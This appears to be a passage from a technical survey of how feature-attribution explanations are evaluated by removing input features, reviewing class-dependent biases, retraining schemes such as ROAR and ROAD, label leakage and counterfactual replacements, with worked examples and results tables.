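Suppose the three-feature model from the previous section, with the score 2.0a + 1.5b + 0.5c − 1.0, is a logistic regression fitted to equal numbers of positives and negatives. If positives made up 10% of the training data instead, and the mix of cases within each class stayed the same, the weights would stay about the same, but the constant would fall by ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.2, to −3.2.

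The input (1, 1, 1) now scores 0.8 instead of 3.0, so removing either a or b flips its label, whereas no single removal did before. With k = 1, an explanation that wrongly ranks b first therefore passes, and a feature picked at random passes two times in three. Negative predictions are now further from the decision boundary, so they are harder to flip. The correct attribution is the same for both versions of the model because their weights are the same, but the flip rates differ.

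### The default class

A model's default class is the one it predicts when most or all features are set to their replacement values. When a, b and c are all zero, the original three-feature model scores −1.0 and predicts negative. If the inputs contain only zeros and ones, replacing a feature with zero can only lower the score or leave it unchanged, so no negative prediction can flip, however good the explanation is.

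Using 1 as the replacement value reverses the problem. The input (0, 0, 1), which could not flip from negative before, now flips once a is set to 1, but no positive prediction can flip. Setting all three features to a value v gives a score of 4v − 1, so the default class changes from negative to positive at v = 0.25. Using the training average doesn't avoid the problem, because when 2% of the training cases are positive, the average case is very close to the average negative case.

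A model may predict "no fraud" because nothing suspicious is present. A deletion test cannot check this reason, because it can only remove features that are present.

Image classifiers also have default classes. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out square patches of photographs and found that the predictions of ResNet-50, a standard image network, drifted towards a few classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". The predictions flipped quickly even when the least relevant patches were blacked out first. Because this drift caused most of the flips, LIME's explanations of ResNet-50 did about as well in a label-flip test as random explanations or LIME's explanations of a different network.

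A medical classifier's default class may be "healthy". Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, describe a network that correctly finds a tumour in a brain scan but switches to "healthy" when black patches cover irrelevant parts of the image, even though the tumour is still visible. On such a network, nearly any explanation of a "tumour" prediction would get a high flip rate. Sridhar and colleagues measure this bias by comparing how often the network predicts each class before and after parts of the input are randomly removed. A tester can make that comparison before running any explainer.

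### Flip counts that match the size of one class

The problem came up early in research on time series, which are sequences of measurements such as engine vibrations. *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of XAI Methods on Time Series* (2019) warned that a zero could itself indicate an anomaly. In *A Deep Dive into Perturbations as Evaluation Technique for Time Series XAI*, Schlegel and Keim (2023) counted flips for seven explainers and 16 ways of replacing values. They replaced more and more of each series, up to about three-quarters, and recorded whether the prediction changed at any stage.

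| Dataset | Inputs | Smaller class, approx. | Most common flip count | Highest flip count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FordA | 3,601 | 1,754 | 1,743 | 2,088 (58%) |
| FordB | 3,636 | 1,774 | 1,777 | 3,472 (95%) |

FordA and FordB are two-class fault-detection datasets. On FordB, 49 of the 112 combinations of explainer and replacement each flipped exactly 1,777 predictions. That is almost exactly the number of inputs in the smaller class, and the network classified 99% of these inputs correctly. Most likely, nearly every prediction of one class flipped and almost none of the other did. Schlegel and Keim similarly suspected that the FordB network had learned to recognise one class and put everything else in the other.

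These counts provide very little information about the explainers. Six of the seven tied, or nearly tied, under most of the replacements that changed individual points, including zero, the mean, the minimum, the maximum and random values. Only replacing runs of neighbouring points changed this pattern on FordB, and replacing them with zeros gave the highest count, 3,472.

In *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) later summarised this study as finding that at most 60% of predictions flipped on most datasets. That is true of FordA, but not of the best result on FordB or of the third dataset, ElectricDevices, which has seven classes and where one combination flipped 8,906 of 8,926 predictions. Many of the counts stop at the size of one class, which is more telling than the 60% figure.

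### Gaps between classes in a balanced sample

Baer and colleagues measured such gaps directly. They used the three datasets above and Wafer, in which the rarer of two classes makes up 11% of the test data. They trained ResNet and InceptionTime networks and applied five explainers: plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input), Gradient SHAP (a gradient-based approximation to SHAP) and occlusion. The replacements were zero, two kinds of random noise, the original value with its sign reversed, the original value inverted around the maximum, a local average, and a grid of constants from −2 to 2. They drew 300 test inputs from each class so that the mix of classes could not affect the results.

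Their measure was the degradation score, which uses probabilities instead of flips. They replaced 2% of the time points at a time, up to half the series, once starting with the most relevant points and once with the least relevant. The score is the average gap between the two curves:

DS = (1/m) × Σ (pᵢ, least relevant first − pᵢ, most relevant first)

where pᵢ is the probability of the explained class after step i, and m is the number of steps. It ranges from −1 to 1, and a ranking that does no better than its own reverse scores 0. To penalise uneven results, Baer and colleagues proposed a class-adjusted score:

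DS_c = DS − α × ½ |DS₁ − DS₀|

DS₁ and DS₀ are the average scores for the two classes, and α sets the size of the penalty. With classes of equal size and α = 1, the value used in the paper, the formula reduces to the lower of the two class scores. Both class scores can therefore be calculated from the published averages, and the table gives them for occlusion on InceptionTime.

| Dataset | Replacement | Average | Better class | Worse class |
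|---|---|---|---|---|
| FordA | Zero | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.00 |
| FordA | Gaussian noise | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| FordB | Zero | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| FordB | Gaussian noise | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.03 |
| Wafer | Zero | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.02 |
| Wafer | Gaussian noise | −0.20 | 0.01 | −0.42 |

In every row but the last, nearly all of the average comes from one class. In the last row, removing the least relevant points of one class did far more damage than removing the most relevant ones. An explainer that looked good when zeros replaced the removed points looked worse than useless when noise replaced them.

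FordA and FordB have nearly equal classes in the training data as well, at 51% and 49%, so class imbalance can't account for their gaps. Either the test fails for one class, or the explanations of that class really are worse. Another FordB result suggests that the test is failing. With the local average as the replacement, occlusion scored 0.19 on class 1 and plain gradients scored −0.16, but on class 0 they scored 0.014 and 0.016. If the test worked on class 0, it should have separated two explainers that differ so much on class 1.

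The choice of constant also mattered. For occlusion on Wafer, again with InceptionTime, the lower class score was 0.06 when the constant was 1 and −0.42 when it was −1.5. Baer and colleagues attribute these gaps to networks learning to associate particular values with particular classes. The evidence for this is indirect, and a more direct check would be to run each network on a series made up entirely of the replacement value and note the predicted class.

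The class-adjusted score, which can be applied to any measure, including flip rates, is useful for warning of a problem but poor for ranking explainers. On a balanced sample with α = 1, explainer A from the earlier example scores 41% − 39% = 2%, and B scores 22.5% − 17.5% = 5%. B scores higher because of a small advantage on negatives, which may be the class that can hardly flip. A scores higher for any α below about 0.86, so the ranking depends on α, which has no obviously correct value.

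With many classes, the score has the opposite weakness. It averages the differences over all pairs of classes, and Baer and colleagues caution that this may understate the effect on the ElectricDevices dataset. Suppose six classes score 0.30 and the seventh scores 0. The average score is 0.26 and the penalty is only 0.04, even though the test fails completely for one class.

### When the location of the evidence is known

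To find out whether explanations are really worse for one class, the tester needs to know where the evidence is. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) built artificial data for this purpose in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* Each series had 150 points of random noise, with a level shift, a pulse, a wave or a rising trend added at a random position. In half of the eight datasets, this pattern was twice as strong in class 1 as in class 0, and in the other half it was twice as long. The classes were the same size in every dataset.

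They trained ResNet and InceptionTime on 1,000 series from each dataset and explained 300 test predictions with gradients, Integrated Gradients and occlusion. Accuracy was at least 90% except for InceptionTime on pulses of different strengths, where it was 72%. They then computed two scores. The first was the degradation score, with zeros or noise as the replacement. The second measured how well the highest-ranked points matched the pattern's true location, using the area under a precision-recall curve, rescaled so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

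The location score was higher for class 1 in seven of the eight datasets, while the degradation score was higher for class 0 in six. Across individual series, the correlation between the two scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.29, depending on the dataset and class. The table gives some per-class results with zero as the replacement.

| What differs between classes | Network | Explainer | Degradation score, class 0 / class 1 | Location score, class 0 / class 1 |
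|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of wave | ResNet | Integrated Gradients | 0.78 / −0.07 | 0.17 / 0.26 |
| Strength of wave | ResNet | Occlusion | 0.56 / 0.23 | 0.31 / 0.68 |
| Strength of trend | ResNet | Integrated Gradients | 0.45 / 0.05 | 0.07 / 0.28 |
| Strength of trend | InceptionTime | Integrated Gradients | −0.01 / 0.72 | 0.45 / 0.59 |
| Length of pulse | InceptionTime | Integrated Gradients | 0.02 / 0.54 | 0.25 / 0.71 |

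In the first row, Integrated Gradients looks excellent on class 0 and useless on class 1 under the removal test, even though it located the wave somewhat better in class 1. The two trend rows are the most informative because they share the same data, explainer and replacement value, yet the class with the higher degradation score changes with the network, so the cause must lie partly in what each network learned.

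ResNet's class 0 predictions collapsed when part of the wave was removed, even though removing part of a weak wave makes it weaker still and might be expected to preserve the prediction. A tester has to measure the default class because intuition about the data can be wrong.

Baer and colleagues acknowledge that a network may recognise a level shift by its edges alone, in which case an explainer that correctly marked only the edges would get a poor location score. In the datasets with patterns of different lengths, they also removed 60 points from class 1 series and only 30 from class 0, which complicates comparisons between the classes. The disagreement also appears in the datasets with patterns of different strengths, which don't have that problem. The location scores also differ between classes, so some of the gap between per-class results may reflect real differences in the explanations.

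### Rebalancing the training data

Class imbalance is commonly handled by changing the training data. The best-known method, SMOTE, adds artificial cases of the rare class, each placed between a real case and one of its near neighbours. According to *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), more than 34,000 works cite the 2002 paper that introduced it. However, training on rebalanced data produces a different model, and its explanations may differ too.

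Văduva, Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Measuring the Fragility of Trust*, trained four tree-based models on three business datasets, with and without SMOTE. They added about 3% random noise to the numerical features of 100 test cases, 20 times each, and measured how much the SHAP scores moved. Their index, CIES, is

CIES = max(0, 1 − average change in the scores / size of the original scores)

with both quantities weighted towards the top-ranked features. A value of 1 means that the explanation did not change at all. The largest effects were on records of 1,470 employees, 16% of whom had left their jobs.

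| Model | CIES, original data | CIES, with SMOTE |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| XGBoost | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| LightGBM | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| CatBoost | 0.96 | 0.87 |

Over all three datasets, CIES fell in nine of 12 comparisons and rose slightly in three. The changes were small outside the employee data, in the two datasets where 27% and 30% of cases were positive. The employee data had the greatest imbalance but also the most features, so three datasets are too few to tell whether SMOTE does more harm when the imbalance is greater. CIES measures robustness, not fidelity, so it may have fallen only because the models themselves had become more sensitive to noise.

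More reassuringly, *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) found that the average SHAP importance of each feature on a German credit dataset was nearly the same with and without SMOTE, with a rank correlation of 0.96. This fits the CIES results, where Văduva and colleagues found changes of less than 0.03 on the same data. However, an average over many applicants can stay the same even when individual explanations change.

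SMOTE damaged the model's probabilities in that study, which matters for label-flip tests. Rebalancing the three-feature model would move its constant from −3.2 back to −1.0. The attributions would keep their order, but the prediction for (1, 1, 1) would flip after two removals instead of one. Flip rates from before and after rebalancing are therefore not comparable, even if the explanations are identical.

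Which treatment disturbs explanations least also depends on the measure. In *How Class Imbalance Treatments Distort SHAP Attribution Fidelity*, Kara ranked six treatments by the errors they cause in SHAP scores. The same treatments generally came out best on measures based on the order of the features, but measures based on the total size of the errors gave a largely unrelated ranking, with correlations between −0.20 and 0.33.

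An alternative is to move the decision threshold, which leaves the model unchanged. In the *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* benchmark, tuning the threshold beat SMOTE on a measure that balances accuracy across the two classes, and with strong models, weighting the classes during training did about as well as SMOTE. Moving the threshold doesn't affect the attributions of the model's score, but it changes which predictions count as positive and how far they are from flipping. A label-flip test should therefore use the deployed system's threshold.

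### What the remedies leave unsolved

Reporting a flip rate for each predicted class is the easiest and most useful remedy. It would have exposed the FordB pattern, and it lets readers recompute the overall rate for any mix of classes. Averages also hide gaps between groups of people. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, found that simple surrogate models reproduced a classifier's outputs less accurately for some demographic groups than for others, with gaps of up to 7%. Balancing the groups when fitting the surrogates narrowed the gaps but didn't close them. Per-class rates still have wide margins of error when a class is small, and they don't show whether a low rate comes from a bad explanation or from the default class.

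Giving each class equal weight stops the common class from dominating the flip rate. In the example with 10 positives and 490 negatives, it restores A's lead, but the margin of error grows from under 2 points to about 12 because half of the result now rests on 10 cases. Classes that cannot flip also still count toward the average, so with zero as the replacement value, even a perfect explainer of the three-feature model could not exceed 50%. Equal weights are not always appropriate either, since a lender that has to explain only its refusals has little use for the flip rate on approvals.

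A random-removal control for each class shows how much of a rate is due to the explainer. If random removal flipped 75% of positives, A's 80% would be barely better than chance and B's 40% much worse. The control does not help choose between A and B, because subtracting the same value from both leaves the gaps between them unchanged, and their order still reverses at 7% positives. In a class where nothing flips, the control and every explainer score zero, so the test is uninformative there.

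Using several replacement values can make an untestable class testable, as using both 0 and 1 does for the three-feature model. Baer and colleagues recommend choosing replacements that push predictions towards different classes. Using different values is not enough by itself, since most of the single-point replacements on FordB led to the same count. On FordA, the best-performing method also depended on the replacement. Plain gradients did best with runs of unusually low values, and occlusion did best with zeros. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter et al., 2026) treats removal scores as conditional on such choices. There is no agreed way to combine these scores into one ranking.

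Sridhar and colleagues instead correct the model's outputs with a linear adjustment, which has only six parameters for a two-class model. They fit it so that predictions on randomly altered inputs match those on the originals. This reduced the drift between classes on medical images, text and tables. The adjustment complicates label-flip tests, however, because it is fitted to prevent the flips they count. The resulting flip rate describes the adjusted model, which may not be the one whose decisions need explaining.

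## Experiments that separate reliance on a feature from damage to the input

A removal test can give a misleading result in two ways. The label may flip because the altered input is unlike anything in the training data, even if the model did not rely on the removed features. It may also stay the same when the model did rely on them, because another feature carries the same information.

The false flips are caused by what researchers call the out-of-distribution problem. If a network was trained only on ordinary photographs, its output may be unreliable for photographs with black squares in them. The tendency to predict a default class is one form of this problem.

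Redundancy causes the missing flips, as with the applicant who had both a salary and a guarantor. Take a model of the same kind that outputs 1 if either a or b is present and ignores c. On the input (1, 1, 1), it behaves like this:

| Features removed | Output |
|---|---|
| a | 1 |
| b | 1 |
| c | 1 |
| a and c | 1 |
| a and b | 0 |

Removing any single feature leaves the output unchanged, so with k = 1 an explanation that names a gets the same failing score as one that names c. The model uses both a and b, but the output changes only when both are removed.

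Removing more features at once catches redundant ones that removing fewer would leave in place, but it also makes the input less realistic.

### Retraining after removal

In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain") because removing features can create inputs unlike the model's training data. The tester runs the explainer on every training and test input, replaces the 10% of features it ranks highest with an uninformative value, and trains a new model on the altered training set. The altered test inputs then resemble the new model's training data. The tester compares this model's accuracy with that of a model trained after random removal, and repeats the comparison at 20%, 30% and so on. If accuracy falls further than with random removal, the explainer found informative features.

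ROAR can still give misleading results when features are redundant. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a review that reads "The movie is great. I really liked it." If the explainer picks "great" and the tester masks it, a retrained model can learn from "liked" instead, and its accuracy hardly falls. A poor ROAR result may therefore mean that the explainer was wrong or that other features carry the same information.

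Their version, Recursive ROAR, runs the explainer again on each retrained model before the next round of removal. The second model relies on "liked", so a faithful explainer ranks that word highly and the tester masks it too. Madsen and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 16 features, four of which carried the same signal, and used a linear model's weights as the explanation. Recursive ROAR, unlike ordinary ROAR, gave the same curve as removing the features in the correct order.

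They then applied it to eight text datasets and two models, an LSTM (an older type of network that reads words in sequence) and RoBERTa (a transformer). The score is the area between the explainer's performance curve and the random one, as a percentage of the largest possible area, so a score of zero means the explainer did no better than random.

| Dataset | Gradient, LSTM | Integrated Gradients, LSTM | Gradient, RoBERTa | Integrated Gradients, RoBERTa |
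|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 3.1 | 32.5 | 25.4 | 35.1 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 18.7 | −13.9 | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| Reasoning puzzles (bAbI-3) | 73.0 | 25.9 | 34.0 | −27.9 |

Integrated Gradients takes about 50 times as much computation as a plain gradient, but it did worse than random removal in two of these six cases. On the sentence pairs, changing only the model moved it from worse than random to the best result in the row.

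### What the data contain and what the model uses

Madsen and colleagues concede that their test evaluates an explainer for a model architecture rather than for a particular trained model, which is a serious limitation. The lender in the earlier example asks for both monthly and annual income, but its model reads only the annual figure. A correct explanation therefore ranks annual income first. When the tester removes that field and retrains the model, the new model learns from the monthly figure and is just as accurate, so the correct explanation fails the test. An explainer that listed both income fields for every lender would do better, even though this model ignores one of them.

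A retrained model's accuracy measures how much information about the label is left in the data, but a refused applicant wants to know which features the original model used. Retraining can show this only if the original model uses every informative feature, roughly in proportion to how informative it is, and ordinary training doesn't guarantee that. Recursive ROAR would remove the monthly figure in its second round, but by then the explainer is explaining the retrained model instead of the original.

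### When the gaps reveal the class

A retrained model can also learn from the pattern of removed pixels. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, describe a task where the class is whether an object is on the left or right of an image. A good explainer marks the object, so the tester blanks out those pixels. The retrained model then learns that a blank on the left means "left". Its accuracy stays high, so the good explainer gets a bad score.

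Their proof uses mutual information, written I(A; B), which is the amount by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Let C be the class, M the mask that records which pixels are missing, and x′ the altered image. Then

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

The left-hand side limits how accurate a retrained model can be. On the right, I(x′; C | M) is the class information in the remaining pixel values, which is what the tester wants to measure, and I(M; C) is the class information in the shape of the mask. The subtracted term, I(M; C | x′), is the class information the mask would add to the altered image. If every missing pixel has the same shade of grey, the mask is visible in the image, so this term is zero and I(M; C) counts in full.

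The leak can be large. Rong and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, using only the masks and no pixel values. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

Their remedy, ROAD ("remove and debias"), makes the gaps hard to see. It fills each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for each of the four diagonal ones, and adds a little noise. When neighbouring pixels are also missing, it solves for all the missing values together.

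The ROAD paper ranked eight explainers twice, once by removing the most relevant pixels first and once by removing the least relevant first. When a fixed value replaced the removed pixels, the two rankings had a correlation of −0.01. One smoothed version of Integrated Gradients ranked worst among the method's variants in one order and best in the other. With ROAD's filling and retraining, the correlation rose to 0.61. ROAD also made retraining almost unnecessary, since rankings with and without it correlated at 0.84 for one removal order and 0.94 for the other. Skipping retraining cut the time for one explainer from 78 minutes to 33 seconds and keeps the test on the original model.

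Two removal orders could agree because they share an error, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement with the truth. ROAD's filling also leaves some information behind. Adjacent pixels in CIFAR-10 have a correlation of 0.89, so the average of a pixel's neighbours is often close to the value the tester meant to remove. The filling method also has no direct equivalent for words or form fields, where neighbouring values are poor predictors of a missing one.

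### Explanations that were given the answer

Most explainers, including LIME and SHAP, explain the score of one chosen class. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) illustrates the effect of choosing the true label with a hypothetical discharge note containing the words "denies chest pain". Given the full note, the patient's probability of readmission is 55%. An explanation of "readmitted" gives "denies" a low score because the word counts against that class. Keeping only the top-ranked words makes the note seem to report chest pain, which raises the probability to 80%.

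If the patient really was readmitted, an explainer scores higher on a retention test when it drops evidence against readmission. Jethani and colleagues prove that features selected in this way can predict the true labels better, on average, than the complete inputs, because the selection carries information from the label that the tester supplied.

They looked for this effect in heart recordings, retinal photographs and discharge summaries. For each dataset they trained a single evaluation model on randomly masked inputs, so it could not learn any explainer's mask patterns. On all three datasets, many of the seven common explainers produced subsets of the input that predicted the true label better than the full input did. An imperfect evaluation model could cause some of that excess, so they also ran versions of SHAP that explain the whole set of class probabilities and provably cannot leak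 the label on average. Those versions exceeded the full-input score by much less, which suggests that leakage was the main cause.

Label-flip tests avoid this if they explain the predicted class, because the model computed its prediction from the input, so the prediction adds no information beyond the input. The explanation can still leave out evidence against the prediction, which makes the model look more certain than it was.

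In a deletion test with retraining, the same leak can make an explainer look less faithful than it is. Madsen and colleagues describe an explainer that marks "bad" as a sign of a negative review. The tester masks "bad" in negative reviews but leaves it in positive ones, so a retrained model can learn that "bad" indicates a positive review, and its accuracy may rise.

### Keeping the top features and retraining

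In some ROAR experiments, popular explainers do no better than random. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues reproduced this result in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (2026) and proposed a cause. They removed 90% of the pixels from the images in three datasets and retrained. Removing pixels chosen by plain gradients, SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients left the new networks more accurate than removing random pixels did.

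Their explanation, the "sign issue", concerns pixels with negative scores. Suppose upright ears add 1 to a network's raw score for "husky" and 2 to its score for "wolf", and both scores start at 0. The husky score rises, but with only these two classes its probability falls from 50% to 27%, so a post-hoc explanation of that probability gives the ears a negative score. ROAR removes the pixels with the highest scores first, so it leaves the ears in the picture. If the classes also include lorries, the retrained network can still use the ears to tell huskies from lorries.

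Cai and colleagues therefore keep the top features and remove the rest. If the explainer is good, the retrained network should have high accuracy. With the top 10% of pixels kept, Integrated Gradients ranked first of the three on every dataset, whereas under ROAR it ranked best on one dataset and worst on another. Another variant retrains only the network's final layer, using a tenth of the training data and a tenth of the training time, which makes it about 100 times faster. Because the layers that process the image stay frozen, the result also better reflects the original network.

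They then combined this variant with its reverse, which removes the features with the largest absolute scores. The table gives the area between the two accuracy curves on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. A larger area is better.

| Explainer | ResNet-50 | SwinT (a transformer) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 2.84 | −5.02 |
| SmoothGrad | 9.58 | 14.43 |
| Integrated Gradients | 21.50 | 3.31 |
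| Smoothed Integrated Gradients | 30.07 | 30.05 |

Integrated Gradients nearly failed on SwinT. Cai and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that effects cancel along the method's straight path. For the function (x₁ − x₂)², x₁ and x₂ stay equal along the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The derivatives are therefore zero at every point, and both features score zero, although changing either one alone would change the output. Adding noise moves the path off this line, which may be why the smoothed version performs better.

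The keep-and-retrain results warrant caution for two reasons. First, Cai and colleagues expected on theoretical grounds that Integrated Gradients would win, then treated its win as a sign that the test works, which is partly circular. The SwinT result is less open to this objection because it went against their expectation. Second, the shape of a mask reveals the class whether the tester removes the marked pixels or keeps them, but in a retention test this mask leakage raises the explainer's score. Since masks alone supported almost 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10, high accuracy with the top 10% of pixels may be due in good part to those pixels' positions. Freezing most of the network limits the leakage but may not prevent it.

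### Random masks and limited removal

*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes a copy of the model once, briefly continuing its training on inputs with random parts missing. No explainer chooses these parts, so the gaps carry no information about the class, and the same copy can be used for every explainer.

The removal step then stays within what the copy has seen. Instead of removing all s top-ranked features, the tester removes a random selection of them, and the number removed is

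min(α × s, β × d)

where d is the number of features in the input, α is the chosen fraction of the top features, and β is the largest share that went missing during fine-tuning. With 1,000 features, α = 50% and β = 10%, a top set of 100 loses 50 features. A top set of 600 would lose 300, but the limit reduces that to 100.

To test whether the method ranks explainers correctly, Zheng and colleagues created a set of explainers whose correct order they knew. They took an established explainer and replaced 0%, 20%, 40% and so on, up to 100%, of its output with noise, since more noise should make the explanation worse. The table gives the rank correlation between each test's ordering and the correct one when the tester removes important pixels. Signs are adjusted so that 1 is a perfect match and −1 is the exact reverse. "Partial removal" is an earlier method, R-Fidelity, that removes random selections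 without fine-tuning. Grad-CAM is an explainer that marks broad regions of an image using gradients at an inner layer.

| Dataset and original explainer | Plain removal | ROAR | Partial removal | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, squared SmoothGrad | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | −0.81 | −0.99 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| Tiny ImageNet, squared SmoothGrad | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
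| Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the second row, plain removal and ROAR put the explanations in nearly the reverse of the correct order, ranking noise above Grad-CAM. A likely reason is that noise scatters the missing pixels over the whole image, which may disrupt a network more than one solid gap does. In the other three rows, partial removal without fine-tuning already ranked the explanations perfectly, so most of the improvement came from removing less. On short film reviews, plain removal also ranked the explanations correctly, so F-Fidelity could not improve the ranking.

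A test that passes this check by telling an explainer from a noisier copy of itself may still be unable to choose between LIME and SHAP, which may differ in subtler ways. The fine-tuned copy is also not the deployed model, and fine-tuning on inputs with missing features may have made it rely on more features.

F-Fidelity also fails to handle redundant features. In the either-feature model, a correct explanation ranks a and b as the top two features. With α = 50%, the tester removes one of them each time, but the other keeps the output at 1, so the correct explanation scores zero.

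### Natural replacements for words

Retraining a large language model for every explainer is rarely practical, so researchers have concentrated on better replacements and controls. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, mask the 10% of words that the explainer ranks highest and have a second language model fill the gaps with text that fits a different label. If the classifier's prediction does not flip, they mask another 10%, up to half of the text. A faithful explainer should need fewer masked words to flip the prediction.

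They called an altered sentence unnatural if the classifier assigned it a lower probability than it assigned to 99% of the original sentences. The table shows how often that happened on film reviews when they used KernelSHAP, a sampling version of SHAP, to choose the words. Both classifiers are versions of Google's Gemma-2b, one fine-tuned for the task and the other a general model trained to follow instructions.

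| What happens to the top words | Fine-tuned classifier | General model |
|---|---|---|
| A mask symbol replaces them | 0.0% | 98.5% |
| The tester deletes them | 0.6% | 81.4% |
| The editor rewrites them | 0.7% | 1.7% |

Nearly every masked sentence was unnatural for the general model, and the editor solved this problem. By the same measure, masked sentences were not unnatural for the fine-tuned classifier. However, fine-tuning may have made the classifier worse at judging ordinary text, which would raise the threshold for counting a sentence as unnatural.

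On the fine-tuned classifier, with the smallest editor, ranking words by gradient size needed 33.5% of the words in short film reviews to flip the label. Random choice needed 44.6%, KernelSHAP 44.1% and Integrated Gradients 45.7%, so the two best-known methods were no better than chance. On news stories, every method was within about two points of random. These results may understate how well Integrated Gradients works, because it ran with only five steps, compared with 50 in the study by Madsen and colleagues. Counting failures as 50% also compresses the differences between methods.

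The editor can also cause a flip by replacing a weak word with a strong one, because it writes towards a different label. For example, changing "a good film" to "no good film" may flip the prediction through the influence of "no", even though the classifier did not rely on "a".

### Equal amounts of text

Even when the altered text reads naturally, a comparison is unfair if one explainer keeps more text than another, as can happen in the "soft" tests that Huang and Chan corrected. In their test on long film reviews with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, random scores kept 80 words on average and Integrated Gradients kept 18. Random scores got the better uncorrected retention score, 0.132 versus 0.089, because they left more of the review intact.

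With the amount of text held equal, random scores came last in the retention test, averaging 0.427 over five datasets, while the other methods ranged from 0.459 to 0.505. The deletion test gave a less clear result, as random scores averaged 0.779 and beat three of the eight real methods. Huang and Chan's own explainer, Grad-ELLM, came first with 0.919, but that lead depends on a single question-answering dataset where scores run as high as 2.4. On the other four datasets, Grad-ELLM averaged 0.55, slightly behind the model's raw attention weights at 0.57. On short film reviews, most methods beat random scores in the retention test only when at least half of the text remained.

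### Comparing with random words under several replacements

A random-removal control can also absorb some of the damage from strange inputs, since random and ranked removal both produce them. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, build a statistical test on this idea. They keep the top 20% of words and calculate how much of the prediction survives:

(score with kept words − score with no words) / (score with all words − score with no words)

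In their example, a review scores 0.78 for "positive", its two top words alone score 0.72, and an empty text scores 0.50. The two words therefore keep 0.22 of the review's 0.28 gain over the empty text, or 79%. The researchers repeat this with 50 random pairs of words. If the explanation beats 46 of them, its win rate is 92%. An explainer no better than chance would average about 50%.

They either delete the remaining words or replace them with stretches of text from other examples, so that the input keeps its natural length and look. They first filter out words in the replacement text that indicate a label. They tested seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows win rates for explanations based on attention, the weights a transformer uses to combine information from different words.

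| Model and task | Deletion | Replacement text |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, sentence pairs | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Qwen 2.5, sentence pairs | 77.3% | 77.5% |
| Llama 3.2, long film reviews | 71.3% | 91.8% |

The two results in the first row would support opposite conclusions about the same explanations. The third row shows that deletion doesn't always give the more favorable result, because removing 80% of a long review damages it badly, whichever words remain. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both results and trusting an explainer more when they agree. That is sensible, but when the results disagree, readers still can't tell which is closer to the truth. Replacement text can carry its own sentiment, which competes with the words under test.

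They also report that 18 of 56 combinations of model, task and explainer did worse than chance on English text with deletion. Fourteen of these used gradients, which tended to favour function words at the start of a sentence. The count overstates the problem somewhat, because nine of the 18 win rates were between 45% and 50% and only two were below 40%.

The win rate of gradient explanations also varied with the wording of the prompt. For GPT-2 on the sentence pairs, it ranged from 14.7% to 68.6% across three prompts. GPT-2 answered only about a third of these three-choice questions correctly with each prompt, so there may have been little consistent reasoning for an explainer to find.

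### Changing features inside the model

Researchers can also avoid strange text by leaving the text alone and changing the model's internal activity. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) did this with GPT-2 Small in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Theirs had 32,768 features, taken from the middle of GPT-2.

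They trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the sentiment of film reviews from these features, and used SHAP to score how much each feature contributed. They then raised one feature's activity at the last word of a review and measured the change in GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. If SHAP is faithful, features with large scores should have large effects, and the sign of the score should predict the direction of the effect.

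Across 116 features, the size of the SHAP score had a weak but statistically significant correlation with the size of the effect, at 0.256 with a linear probe and 0.279 with a small neural network as the probe. For direction, the correlations were −0.054 and −0.157, and neither differed significantly from zero. The linear probe's own weights predicted direction much better, with a correlation of 0.410, but not size.

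SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a simpler gradient method agreed with one another far more than with the measured effects. When they explained the neural-network probe, the correlations between the methods were 0.42 to 0.80. Agreement among explainers is therefore poor evidence that any of them is right.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited 200 sentences in known ways. When they added a clause with clear sentiment, SHAP scores identified the changed features with an AUROC of 0.792, so a changed feature outranked an unchanged one 79% of the time. When they deleted a sentence's only sentiment word, the AUROC was 0.520, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance. GPT-2's preference still moved in the expected direction in 77% of the deletions, so the deletions did have an effect. Xie and Al-Moubayed suspect that a deletion spreads small changes over many features, none of which stands out.

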